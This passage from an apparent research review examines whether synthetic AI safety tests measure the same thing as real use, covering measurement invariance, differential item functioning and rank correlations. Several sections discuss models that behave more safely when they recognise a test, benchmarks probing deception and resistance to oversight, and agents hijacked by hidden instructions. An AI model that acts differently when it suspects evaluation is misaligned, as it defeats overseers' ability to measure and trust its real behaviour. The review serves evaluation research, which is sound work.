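A standard invariance test can miss the same kind of difference. Suppose every model acts as if its trait level were lower by δ whenever the input is real. Its expected score is then ν + λ(θ − δ), which equals (ν − λδ) + λθ. The data therefore cannot distinguish models that are less safe in real use from real items that are all harder. The usual procedure allows the average trait level to differ between groups, so it attributes the whole shift to the trait and classifies the items as invariant.

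Bratt found an example of this in the European Social Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries how far they trust other people and political institutions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with questionnaires that people completed on their own. Reported trust was much lower in those nine countries than in the previous and following rounds, but it did not drop in the countries that kept interviewers. Bratt had expected the drop, since people may give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Yet the invariance check flagged 6.9% of the parameters for social trust in that round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after.

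An AI model that behaves better whenever an input looks like a test would create the same problem. To catch it, an evaluator has to compare the average levels directly, or give each model a single trait value for both sources so that any shift appears in the intercepts. This is possible only because the same models answer both sets. Using a single trait value also assumes that a model has one underlying tendency in all situations.

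### Comparing people with language models

Most work on measurement invariance in language models compares models with people. If invariance fails in that comparison, Sühr and colleagues conclude that either the test is flawed or the construct differs between models and people. If it fails between synthetic and real inputs, the cause must be the inputs, how models react to them, or the scoring.

Both kinds of study need a sample of models, and it is unclear what such a sample represents. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality but left out factor analysis for this reason. They note that earlier studies found arbitrary factors that did not match those in human data. Instead, they compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks, for example sexism scores with the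 language of reference letters for men and women. The tests correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts, but the scores did not match behaviour and sometimes correlated negatively with it. Test scores can therefore correlate with one another as expected and still be a misleading guide to behaviour.

The invariance test can itself be hard to run, as an audit from August 2026 shows. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models answer a 68-item questionnaire in the role of real Lithuanian employees, and compared the answers with those of 263 employees. They planned an invariance check based on the change in CFI, but dropped it because the software often failed to converge on a solution for the factor models on the shorter scales. Each language model had supplied answers for about 100 invented respondents, more than the number of AI models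 in many safety comparisons.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could still measure how closely the models' loadings resembled those of the employees, using an index on which 1 means identical patterns. For the items on engagement at work, the average was 0.86, but randomly reshuffling the item labels still gave 0.76 on average, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. The audit also found that, on average, 67% of the pairs of scales it checked were too similar in the models' data to count as separate constructs, compared with 33% in the human data. The audit did not test safety prompts directly, but its results suggest that evaluators should compare any similarity in loadings with what chance would produce, and that a study with few models may not be able to test invariance.

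### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Psychologists disagree about whether such a demanding test is necessary. Meredith and Teresi hold that valid comparisons of average scores require equal loadings. They accept that the higher levels of invariance may matter less in basic research, but consider strict invariance necessary for most applications that aim at fairness.

The political scientist Christian Welzel has led much of the opposition. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2023) that many failures of invariance come from arithmetic and do not show that people in different countries understand the questions differently. When a group's average is close to the end of a closed scale, its members have little room to differ, so the associations between items change. Safety scores have the same problem. Suppose that an average model refuses 98% of a set of synthetic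 requests and 50% of the real ones, and that both sets have the same discrimination, a. The slope of the IRT curve is a × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe response, so it is 0.25a at 50% and about 0.02a at 98%. A straight line fitted to the percentages would have a loading about 13 times smaller for the synthetic requests and would wrongly suggest that the two sets measure the trait differently.

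Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. The reply seems right for AI tests, since an evaluator can analyse the individual safe and unsafe responses with thresholds. But the objection still applies to invariance tests on percentages near 0 or 100. If every model refuses every synthetic request, no method can estimate a loading, because the scores do not vary.

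Welzel's other main argument is that a measure should be judged by how it relates to other variables. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to a critic, he complained that scholars reject measures for a lack of "internal coherence" even when the measures have strong "external linkages" with what they should predict. Meuleman and colleagues object that such linkages can validate a measure only if its scores are comparable. In a further reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintained that failures of invariance had not harmed their index's power to explain and predict.

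Evaluators of AI models are in a better position than either side, because they can observe the outcome that matters. A developer with records from 20 released models could check whether synthetic scores predict failure rates in real use, without assuming that the test measures an underlying trait. If the scores do predict failure rates, that is good evidence for the test, even if it fails an invariance check. But this relation, like invariance, may not hold for the next model, and the developer would find out only after release.

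Welzel and colleagues have also argued, according to Bratt, that many measures are sums and not signs of an underlying trait. In Bratt's example, a researcher can add up the units of alcohol that people drink as beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers drink no wine. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for treating people's values as sums. The total harm that a model causes is clearly a sum, however, because harmful answers about medication and about weapons add up whether or not the same models give both. To estimate that total, an evaluator needs the right failure rate and frequency for each kind of request, but does not need a factor model to fit. But a claim about a model's general tendency to comply with harmful requests assumes that the separate failure rates have something in common.

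Other critics mainly object to treating invariance as a prerequisite. Bratt quotes Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who write that the statistical test should not replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that two measurements are equivalent. Bratt also quotes Funder and Gardiner, who call the tone of the debate "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They worry that researchers who collect data in several countries will be worse off than those who collect it only in their own. Safety testing could easily create the same incentive. A developer that tries its prompts on real conversations and reports a failure of invariance learns more than one that never checks, but its test may look worse.

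In Bratt's own results, simple averages of the trust questions correlated at 0.98 or higher with country scores from a method that allows for failures of invariance. But when Bratt followed single countries over time, the correlation for political trust in Belgium was only 0.79. The simple averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow. Simple averages can therefore be good enough, but researchers have to compare them with scores from the other method to find out where they are not.

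The most useful position for AI tests comes from *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (Borsboom, 2006), which argues that scores can be compared without invariance, as long as invariance has been investigated. Bias should be judged against the size of the effect of interest, such as the true difference between two models. Biases can also cancel out. In a test of cognitive impairment, some items favoured English speakers and others favoured Spanish speakers, but the total score was almost unbiased. Removing the worst items could have upset this balance and made the total more biased, so an evaluator who tests prompts for invariance one by one should not automatically delete those that fail.

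Whether a biased item can still rank people within a group depends on the cause of the bias. Borsboom gives the example of an item that asks patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts". Its literal Spanish translation is easier to say, so the item cannot be used to compare English and Spanish speakers, but it can still help to rank patients within each group. Another item, which asks what state the patient is in, probably depends partly on education. Because education also varies within each language group, this item distorts the rankings there too. Similarly, a synthetic prompt that is blunter than the real request can still help to rank models if the bluntness affects them all alike, but its scores cannot be compared with scores from real use. If only some models recognise a prompt as a test, the ranking on the synthetic set will partly reflect skill at recognising tests.

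Borsboom suggests checking for this by fitting a single-trait statistical model to each group separately. If it fits both, the scores may be safe for ranking within each group, even if the groups are not comparable with each other. The check is weaker for AI models because, if the more capable ones are both safer and better at recognising tests, the two traits will rise together and may look like one.

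Borsboom is strictest about measurement invariance when a test is used to select individuals, because biases that cancel out across a group still make individual scores wrong. Meredith had shown that fair selection is impossible in principle without invariance. A decision to release a model is also a judgement about an individual case. If a synthetic test makes some models look 5 points safer than they are and others 5 points less safe, it may be accurate on average over 40 models, but a developer that releases one of the models that looked too safe will still have underestimated its failure rate by 5 points.

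## Differential item functioning, tested prompt by prompt

A set of synthetic prompts can fail an invariance test because a few prompts are badly written or because all of them differ from real requests in the same way. To tell which, an evaluator has to compare each prompt with real requests. Psychologists test individual items for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people with the same level of a trait respond differently to an item depending on their group. Here, the "group" is whether the model receives the synthetic or the real version of a request.

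### Why a gap in pass rates is not DIF

Suppose an evaluator has ten older models' responses to a real request and ten newer models' responses to a synthetic version of it. Both versions have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. If the older models have a trait level of 0 and the newer ones a trait level of 1, 50% of responses to the real request will be safe, compared with 73% for the synthetic one. This gap of 23 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in the models' trait levels. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of current methods, uses "impact" for a difference in the trait itself and "DIF" only for differences in responses that remain between groups with the same trait level.

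DIF can also exist when pass rates are identical. If the newer models answer the real version (difficulty 1) and the older models answer the synthetic version (difficulty 0), half of the responses to each version will be safe. Yet any one of these models would be safer on the synthetic version than on the real one.

Analysts usually measure DIF in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a safe response divided by the probability of an unsafe one. In the two-parameter model, the gap between the versions is a straight line:

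log-odds(real) − log-odds(synthetic) = δ + γθ

If γ is zero, the DIF is uniform. The versions have the same discrimination but different difficulties, so the gap between them is the same at every trait level in log-odds, though not in percentage points. If γ is not zero, the discriminations differ and the DIF is non-uniform.

For example, suppose the synthetic version is the blunt request for bomb-making instructions (a = 1, b = −1), and the real version behaves like the disguised request (a = 2, b = 1). The gap is then 2(θ − 1) − (θ + 1), or θ − 3, which is −3 for model A (θ = 0) and −1 for model B (θ = 2). The synthetic version overstates model A's safety by 61 percentage points and model B's by 7. The two curves cross only at θ = 3, above both models, so non-uniform DIF need not change direction within the range of the models being compared.

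### Three ways to test an item

The oldest of the standard methods comes from epidemiology, where Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for comparing groups of patients after sorting them into similar subgroups. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to exam questions at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. Nobody can observe a test-taker's trait level, so the analyst sorts test-takers into strata by their scores and compares the groups within each stratum. The method then combines the strata into a common odds ratio:

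α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each stratum, A and B are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses to the synthetic version of the prompt, C and D are the same counts for the real version, and N is the total number of responses. An α of 1 means the method found no DIF.

The Mantel-Haenszel method works well for uniform DIF but can miss non-uniform DIF. In an invented example, three strata of 20 models each, from weakest to strongest, give 4, 10 and 16 safe responses to the synthetic version and 8, 10 and 12 to the real one. The real version separates weak models from strong ones much less sharply, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1 because the differences in the lowest and highest strata cancel out.

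Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed logistic regression in 1990 to catch such cases:

log-odds(safe) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

Here, s is the model's score, and g is 0 for the synthetic version and 1 for the real one. A non-zero β₂ indicates uniform DIF, and a non-zero β₃ indicates that the gap changes with the score. If s is −1, 0 and 1 for the three strata in the example, β₂ is zero and β₃ is about −0.98, so the regression detects the change in the gap, which the common odds ratio did not.

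Both methods use the score as a substitute for the trait. This is safest under the Rasch model, a simpler IRT model in which all items have the same discrimination. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, credits Holland and Thayer with proving that Rasch items that work identically in both groups pass the Mantel-Haenszel test if the analyst chooses the matching score properly. When discriminations differ, two groups with the same score can still have different average trait levels, and the method may flag items that have no DIF.

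The IRT likelihood-ratio test, which Wallin and Huang trace to 1993 work by David Thissen and colleagues, estimates the trait instead. The analyst fits the model twice, first keeping the item's discrimination and difficulty the same in both versions and then letting them differ. The test statistic is twice the improvement in the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits. If the log-likelihood rises from −1,204.6 to −1,200.1, the statistic is 9.0, above the 5% cut-off of 5.99 for two extra parameters. To see whether the DIF is uniform, the analyst can fit the model a third time, letting only the difficulty differ.

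All three methods assume that one number summarises how safe a model is. Under the two-parameter formula, a model with a higher trait level is more likely to respond safely to every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) instead gives each model and item a position in a shared space and makes the response depend on the distance between them, so models can differ systematically in which items they do better on. In safety testing, one developer may have trained a model mainly to refuse requests about weapons, and another may have concentrated on self-harm. Their models could have the same total score but respond very differently to a particular prompt, and a comparison of different models matched on that score could mistake this difference for DIF.

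### An invented matched pair

Suppose a user asks for help reading a partner's messages in the middle of a long question about a shared phone plan. An evaluator writes a short synthetic prompt that makes the same request and gives both versions to 60 models. A response counts as safe if the model refuses to help with the spying. The evaluator then divides the models into three strata of 20 by their scores on other items. All the numbers are invented.

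| Score on other items | Safe on the synthetic version | Safe on the real version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20 models | 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Middle 20 models | 14 | 9 | 2.9 |
| Highest 20 models | 18 | 15 | 3.0 |

In the lowest stratum, 8 models are safe on the synthetic version and 15 are unsafe on the real one, so the first term in the numerator is 8 × 15 / 40, or 3.0. The other strata add 3.85 and 2.25, for a total of 9.1. The denominator is 1.5 + 1.35 + 0.75, or 3.6. The common odds ratio is therefore 9.1/3.6, or about 2.53. Among models with similar scores, the odds of a safe response are about two and a half times as high on the synthetic version as on the real one.

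ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35, which here gives about −2.18. The negative sign means that a safe response is easier on the synthetic version. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual categories, which are based on the absolute value. DIF is negligible if that value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero, large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate otherwise. The invented pair therefore shows large DIF if its absolute value is significantly greater than 1.

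DIF of this size is rare in well-made exams. Maeda and Lu examined gender differences on 42,176 English and mathematics items for American schoolchildren. About 6% of the items reached a value of 1 in either direction, and only about 1.2% reached 1.5. The people who wrote the items had followed guidelines designed to prevent bias, whereas someone writing a synthetic prompt may never have seen the real request it should represent.

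Whether the result is secure depends on the test, which has to account for paired responses because the same 60 models answered both versions. The standard calculation assumes that different respondents answered each version. It gives a standard error of about 0.99, so −2.18 would be significantly different from zero but not significantly beyond −1, and the item would count as intermediate.

A common choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the models whose responses to the two versions differ. In the invented data, 40 models are safe on the synthetic version and 29 on the real one. Those totals could mean that 13 models are safe only on the synthetic version and 2 only on the real one, which gives a p-value of about 0.007, or that the figures are 20 and 9, which gives about 0.06. Evaluators therefore need to publish each model's pair of responses as well as the totals.

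*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) takes this approach to questionnaires in Chinese and English. It compares each model's answers to the two versions of an item and uses McNemar-type tests to check whether language affects which items models answer at all. It does not call the result conventional DIF, because the comparison does not adjust for a latent trait.

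Sixty respondents is also a small sample. Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of people in each group, and on average more than 1,300 girls and 1,300 boys answered each of their items. But an evaluator can ask a model the same question many times in fresh conversations, whereas a student would remember it. If one model is safe in 40% of 200 runs on the synthetic version and 25% of 200 runs on the real one, the gap is more than three times its standard error. That is enough to show that the model behaves differently on the two versions, without estimating its trait level. Finding out whether the gap is typical of other models still requires testing more models.

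### The anchor problem

Most DIF methods need some items that work alike in both groups. These anchor items put the groups on a common scale, so that the analyst can tell a difference in the trait from a difference in the other items. Choosing the wrong anchors leads to wrong conclusions. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, the first three of which work identically in two groups. The fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. If the analyst uses the fifth item as the anchor, the first three appear harder for the second group by 0.8, the fourth appears harder by 0.2, and the second group's average trait level appears 0.8 too high. Both accounts fit the responses equally well, so collecting more responses to these items can't show which is right.

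Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that the problem is general. Without further assumptions, an analyst cannot separate DIF from a difference in the trait. They choose the scale that minimises the total size of the DIF effects. If the items have equal discriminations, this recovers the true scale whenever more than half of them have no DIF. They consider it reasonable to assume that most items have no DIF in education, where testing organisations look for a small number of faulty questions to revise or remove.

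Synthetic prompts may well break this assumption, because the features that set them apart, such as a tidy style or an abrupt request, tend to appear in all of them. Suppose that four of five synthetic prompts raise the log-odds of a safe response by 0.9 and the fifth raises it by 1.7. The method would treat 0.9 as the baseline, so it would report a shift of 0 for the first four prompts and 0.8 for the fifth. The evaluator would rewrite the fifth prompt and conclude that the other four were sound. If all five raised the log-odds by 0.9, the method would find no DIF.

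Other ways of choosing anchors have similar weaknesses. One common approach tests each item using all the others as anchors. *Anchor Point Selection* explains that this assumes DIF in opposite directions cancels out across the items, and that false alarms become much more frequent when it does not. Some analysts repeatedly remove flagged items and retest until the remaining set is stable, but this cannot detect a shift that all the prompts share, because such a set is stable from the start.

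Matching on scores has the same problem if different models answer the two versions. Suppose one group of models takes a test of only synthetic prompts, while another takes the real versions. If every synthetic prompt is easier, a weak model in the first group will score the same as a stronger model in the second. The Mantel-Haenszel method will then compare these two models and find that they respond alike.

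### When the same models answer both versions

If the same models answer both versions and each model has a single trait level, the five prompts show their full shifts, which are 0.9 for the first four and 1.7 for the fifth. The invented pair also showed a gap because each stratum contained the same 20 models for both versions.

But a visible shift has two possible explanations. The synthetic version may be easier, for instance because a blunt request is easier to recognise as harmful, or the model may recognise a test and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Both raise the log-odds of a safe response, and holding the trait equal cannot separate them. The difference matters because an evaluator can fix an easy prompt by making the request less obvious, but a model that recognises the test may also recognise the rewritten prompt as a test.

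If only bluntly worded prompts show large shifts, the wording is the more likely cause. If prompts on unrelated topics and in different styles show a similar shift, the cause may be something they all share. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a model may recognise some prompts as tests more easily than others.

It also helps to look at models separately. Suppose 20 of 60 models recognise a set of tests and have a shift of 2.7 on them, while the other 40 have none. The average shift is 0.9, the same as if every model had shifted by 0.9. If recognition is unrelated to the trait level, comparing strata will not reveal the split either. Wallin and Huang review methods for finding hidden groups of respondents for whom items work differently. They warn that finding such groups does not reveal what produced them, so an evaluator would need separate evidence that the 20 models had recognised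 the tests.

Some shifts have legitimate causes. Maeda and Lu found that many of the words associated with DIF in school exams came from minor topics that the exams were supposed to cover, so an item can favour one group without being flawed. They advise against removing flagged items automatically. In a safety test, a real request for the lethal dose of a drug may come with earlier messages showing that the user is a nurse. If the synthetic version omits those messages, it is a different request, and a good model should respond to it differently.

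A difference in discrimination could also come from grading errors. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six capability benchmarks and found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer labels. If the real version of a prompt discriminates much less than the synthetic one, the pair's scores are therefore worth checking by hand.

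Shifts that cancel out in a test's total score may not cancel out in real use. Suppose a test has 20 prompts about medication, on which models are 10 percentage points safer than on the real versions, and 20 about weapons, on which they are 10 points less safe. The total score is accurate for an even mix of real requests. But if nine in ten of the corresponding real requests are about medication, weighting the test results to match will make models look 8 points safer than they are in use. If evaluators report the shift for each type of request, others can calculate the error for a different mix.

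### Translated benchmarks: the nearest completed study

The completed study closest to this kind of prompt-by-prompt comparison is about translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gave language models the same questions in several languages and tested each question for DIF relative to English. The study used only test questions, but its design closely resembles a matched comparison of synthetic and real prompts because the same models answered every version.

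They used MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test with 400 questions in each of seven languages. They tested openly available models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, 102 on MGSM and 103 on Global MMLU. The models produced 568,900 responses, each scored as right or wrong.

For the DIF test, Dhar and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. They ranked the questions by difficulty and chose the quarter whose ranks varied least between languages as anchors. On MGSM this gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test. They used the anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, which removed any overall difference between the languages. They then tested each remaining question for a shift in difficulty. With 187 tests at the 5% level, about nine questions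 would be flagged by chance even if none had DIF, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages compared with English | 10 | 6 |
| Tested questions flagged, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

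On the ETS scale, a shift of 1.14 would be about 2.7, well above the threshold for large DIF. Dhar and colleagues calculate that, for a model with an otherwise even chance of answering correctly, the average shift changes that chance by about 22 percentage points across both benchmarks and by about 38 points among flagged questions. However, these averages ignore the direction of each shift, so errors in estimating difficulty inflate them instead of cancelling out.

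On Global MMLU, Dhar and colleagues flagged 21.0% of questions in Spanish and 69.1% in Swahili. The five languages other than Swahili averaged about 24%. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu had the highest rate, at 63.1% each.

An overall check is not enough, because questions can stay in roughly the same order of difficulty across languages while many of them shift by a large amount. The results for different subjects show this. The order agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, so Dhar and colleagues describe science, technology, engineering and mathematics as more stable under translation. But they flagged 45.1% of the questions in this group, the highest rate of any subject, compared with 23.5% in the humanities.

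Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty for DIF, because discrimination varied too much between languages to supply anchors. On MGSM, discrimination estimates from two halves of the models had a rank correlation of 0.61 within a language, but the correlation between languages was only 0.10. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement between languages. If synthetic and real prompts differ in the same way, non-uniform DIF will be common, and methods that compare only difficulties will miss it.

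The choice of anchors makes the percentages harder to interpret. Dhar and colleagues reserved the most stable quarter of questions as anchors and tested only the rest. The 48.3% flagged on MGSM is a share of those tested questions, which is about 90 in each language, or 36% of all 250. They also used the same responses to choose the anchors and to test the other questions. Wallin and Huang warn that the test's actual error rates then usually differ from its nominal ones.

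The study shows that evaluators can test for DIF item by item with about 100 models, and that rewriting a question can change its difficulty substantially even when the correct answer stays the same. It is much weaker evidence about how often synthetic safety prompts have DIF. Translation can prevent a small model from understanding a question in Swahili, a problem that doesn't arise when both versions are in English. The questions also measured capability, so a model that recognised a test had no reason to behave differently. How often DIF occurs may also differ in larger models.

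The method would also need to change for synthetic prompts. Dhar and colleagues removed the overall difference between languages because they wanted to find questions that had shifted beyond it. In safety testing, an overall difference between synthetic and real prompts may be the most important result, and anchors chosen this way would remove it. An evaluator should therefore first estimate the overall shift by giving each model a single trait level for both versions, and then look for individual prompts that depart from that shift.

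## Whether agreement in ranking shows that two tests measure the same thing

Few researchers have real and synthetic versions of the same request, which they would need to compare tests prompt by prompt. Rankings are easier to compare because they require only two sets of scores for the same models. Much of the published evidence on synthetic tests therefore consists of rank correlations, which range from almost perfect agreement to none.

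### Two measures of agreement

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. An analyst replaces each model's score with its rank on that test and then correlates the two lists of ranks. If no models are tied, the formula is:

r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of models instead:

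τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Both measures run from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order.

Suppose that models W, X, Y and Z fail on 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of synthetic items, and on 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% of real ones. No model changes rank, so the rank correlation between the two tests is 1, even though the synthetic failure rates are 100 times the real ones. A developer who used model Z's synthetic rate to predict failures in 100,000 real requests would expect 10,000 and see 100.

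If Y and Z swapped places in real use, Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.8 and Kendall's to 0.67, so values of the two measures cannot be compared directly. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated tests would rank the models identically by chance about 4% of the time.

Perfect agreement can also hide large differences between items. Suppose the test consists of one request about medication and one about weapons, and the averages are the same as before:

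| Model | Synthetic medication | Synthetic weapons | Synthetic average | Real medication | Real weapons | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.4% |
| X | 45% | 15% | 30% | 0.15% | 0.45% | 0.3% |
| Y | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.2% |
| Z | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.1% |

The models are in the same order in every column. But failures on the medication request fall by a factor of 300 between the test and real use, while failures on the weapons request fall by a factor of only 33. These differences cancel out in the average, which falls by a factor of 100 for every model. An evaluator who relied on the test would choose to fix the medication failures first, although the weapons request is three times as likely to cause a failure in real use.

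Yu and colleagues say that models keep the same ranking when their failure rates are weighted by how common each type of request is. This is true for a single type of request, because the same number multiplies every model's rate, but the ranking may change when the weighted rates are added across several types.

### Nearly the same order from WildChat and Petri

In June 2026, two very different tests ranked chatbots in almost the same order. For the first, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, and had 15 models from four companies write a new final reply to each. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then judged whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without a list of behaviours to look for. The scores for the second test,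 which was synthetic, came from a chart by Jan Leike of Anthropic showing results from Petri, the company's automated auditing tool.

Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order, as would happen if one model moved two places and the others kept their order. Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented.

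They found the agreement surprising. Anthropic built Petri to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight, over many turns. But about 67% of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user turns, and in 3% the user only greeted the model.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. WildChat may pick up a broad safety signal that extends to the serious misbehaviour Petri is meant to find. Or Petri's total scores may depend largely on common failures, such as making up facts, following instructions poorly and complying too readily. In that case, both methods would be measuring general quality, and the agreement would be little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They do not know which explanation is right. Someone with the Petri transcripts could investigate by scoring only the serious failures and ranking the models again.

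The models' ages may also have contributed to the agreement, since both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time. Suppose the 11 models came from two generations, five older and six newer, and both tests rated every newer model as safer than every older one. Even if the tests agreed only by chance within each generation, the expected rank correlation would be 0.75. With three generations of four, four and three models, it would be 0.89. The observed 0.973 is higher, but steady improvement from one release to the next could produce it even if the tests had nothing else in common. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would help rule this out.

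Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour other OpenAI models. When they repeated the grading with o3, an older OpenAI model, the ranking of all 15 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.971 and five of 105 pairs reversed. This shows that the result does not depend on one particular judge, but both judges could share a bias towards OpenAI models, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

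Petri could also agree with WildChat but not with current use, because the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll could compare WildChat with recent ChatGPT traffic only for OpenAI's models. For each of 18 categories of misbehaviour, they ranked five models by how often it occurred in each source, and the rank correlation averaged 0.57. With five models, a correlation of 0.6 means that three of the ten pairs of models are in the opposite order.

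In a permutation test, an average correlation this high was very unlikely to arise by chance. But all 18 categories involve the same five models, so one model that was better in every category could raise many of the correlations at once. The lower figure does not show that WildChat predicts real use worse than it predicts Petri, because the comparison with real use also involves closely related models from one company and rates for single categories, which are noisier than totals. The correlations also don't measure how accurately WildChat predicts the rates themselves.

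### Tests that agree for other reasons

Psychologists call strong agreement between tests of the same trait convergent validity, and weaker agreement between tests of different traits discriminant validity. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both by measuring each of several traits with several methods. If two questionnaires correlate more strongly than a questionnaire and an interview about the same trait, the shared method may be responsible.

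Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, and calculated Spearman correlations between all pairs. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, while benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed as well as benchmarks of the same capability did. A high correlation between two benchmarks meant to measure reasoning is therefore weak evidence that both do, since either might agree just as well with a test of knowledge.

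They also found that benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agreed better than benchmarks of the same concept. The clearest mismatch was BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Its accuracy scores ranked models more as reasoning tests did than as other bias tests did. A developer could raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because two benchmarks may reasonably define "bias" differently. Their results still provide a useful standard for the WildChat comparison. Petri and WildChat scores share a method, since both come from language models that judge transcripts. A correlation of 0.973 would be stronger evidence that both measure the same safety trait if the same 11 models ranked differently on tests of mathematics or general knowledge.

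### Several traits behind one safety ranking

A single ranking by safety makes sense only if the scores behind it mostly measure one thing. In the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, one factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and a third added only 8 percentage points. The statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors did not fully agree, so the researchers are confident only that there are at least two.

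Two of the three factors, truthfulness and refusal strictness, had a correlation of only 0.01, so how strictly a model refuses is almost no help in predicting how truthful it is. There was also a strong trade-off between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between scores on OR-Bench-Hard and scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

Any overall ranking depends on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless requests that look harmful, while a more permissive model refuses 80% of the first kind and answers 85% of the second. If both kinds count equally, the permissive model scores higher, 82.5 to 67.5. But five of the eight benchmarks test the refusal of harmful requests, and only one tests over-refusal. Weighted five to one, the strict model scores higher, 85.8 to 80.8.

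Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how far averaging hides the disagreement between benchmarks. Across all eight, the average correlation between scores on two benchmarks was only 0.10. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the over-refusal test, it was −0.18. It rose to 0.78 when they reversed the over-refusal scores so that all three increased with strictness. Averaging the three after this reversal gives a more coherent measure, but one of strictness, which gives a model a higher score for refusing harmless requests. Using an average of the three to measure good behaviour requires deciding how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

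Combining tests of different traits can hide agreement between two rankings. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new safety prompts from records of real AI incidents and compared the resulting ranking of 24 models with the ranking from nine established tests. Kendall's correlation was −0.016, so almost half of the pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings, as expected by chance. Seven of the nine tests checked whether models refused harmful prompts, and the other two checked for harmful language in the output. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670, so about 83% of pairs were in the same order.

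Deniz and colleagues looked for the cause after they had seen the disagreement, so the split into seven and two needs confirming on other models. Both sides of the comparison also consisted of test prompts. But the result shows that a rank correlation near zero does not always mean a synthetic test is useless. The test may combine a good measure of one trait with a measure of something else that cancels it out.

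Safety benchmarks for agents rank models even less consistently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks using Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). W was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, attacks on both models succeeded every time.

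These benchmarks measure different risks, so we shouldn't expect them to rank models identically. But at most one of four unrelated rankings can match the order of models in real use.

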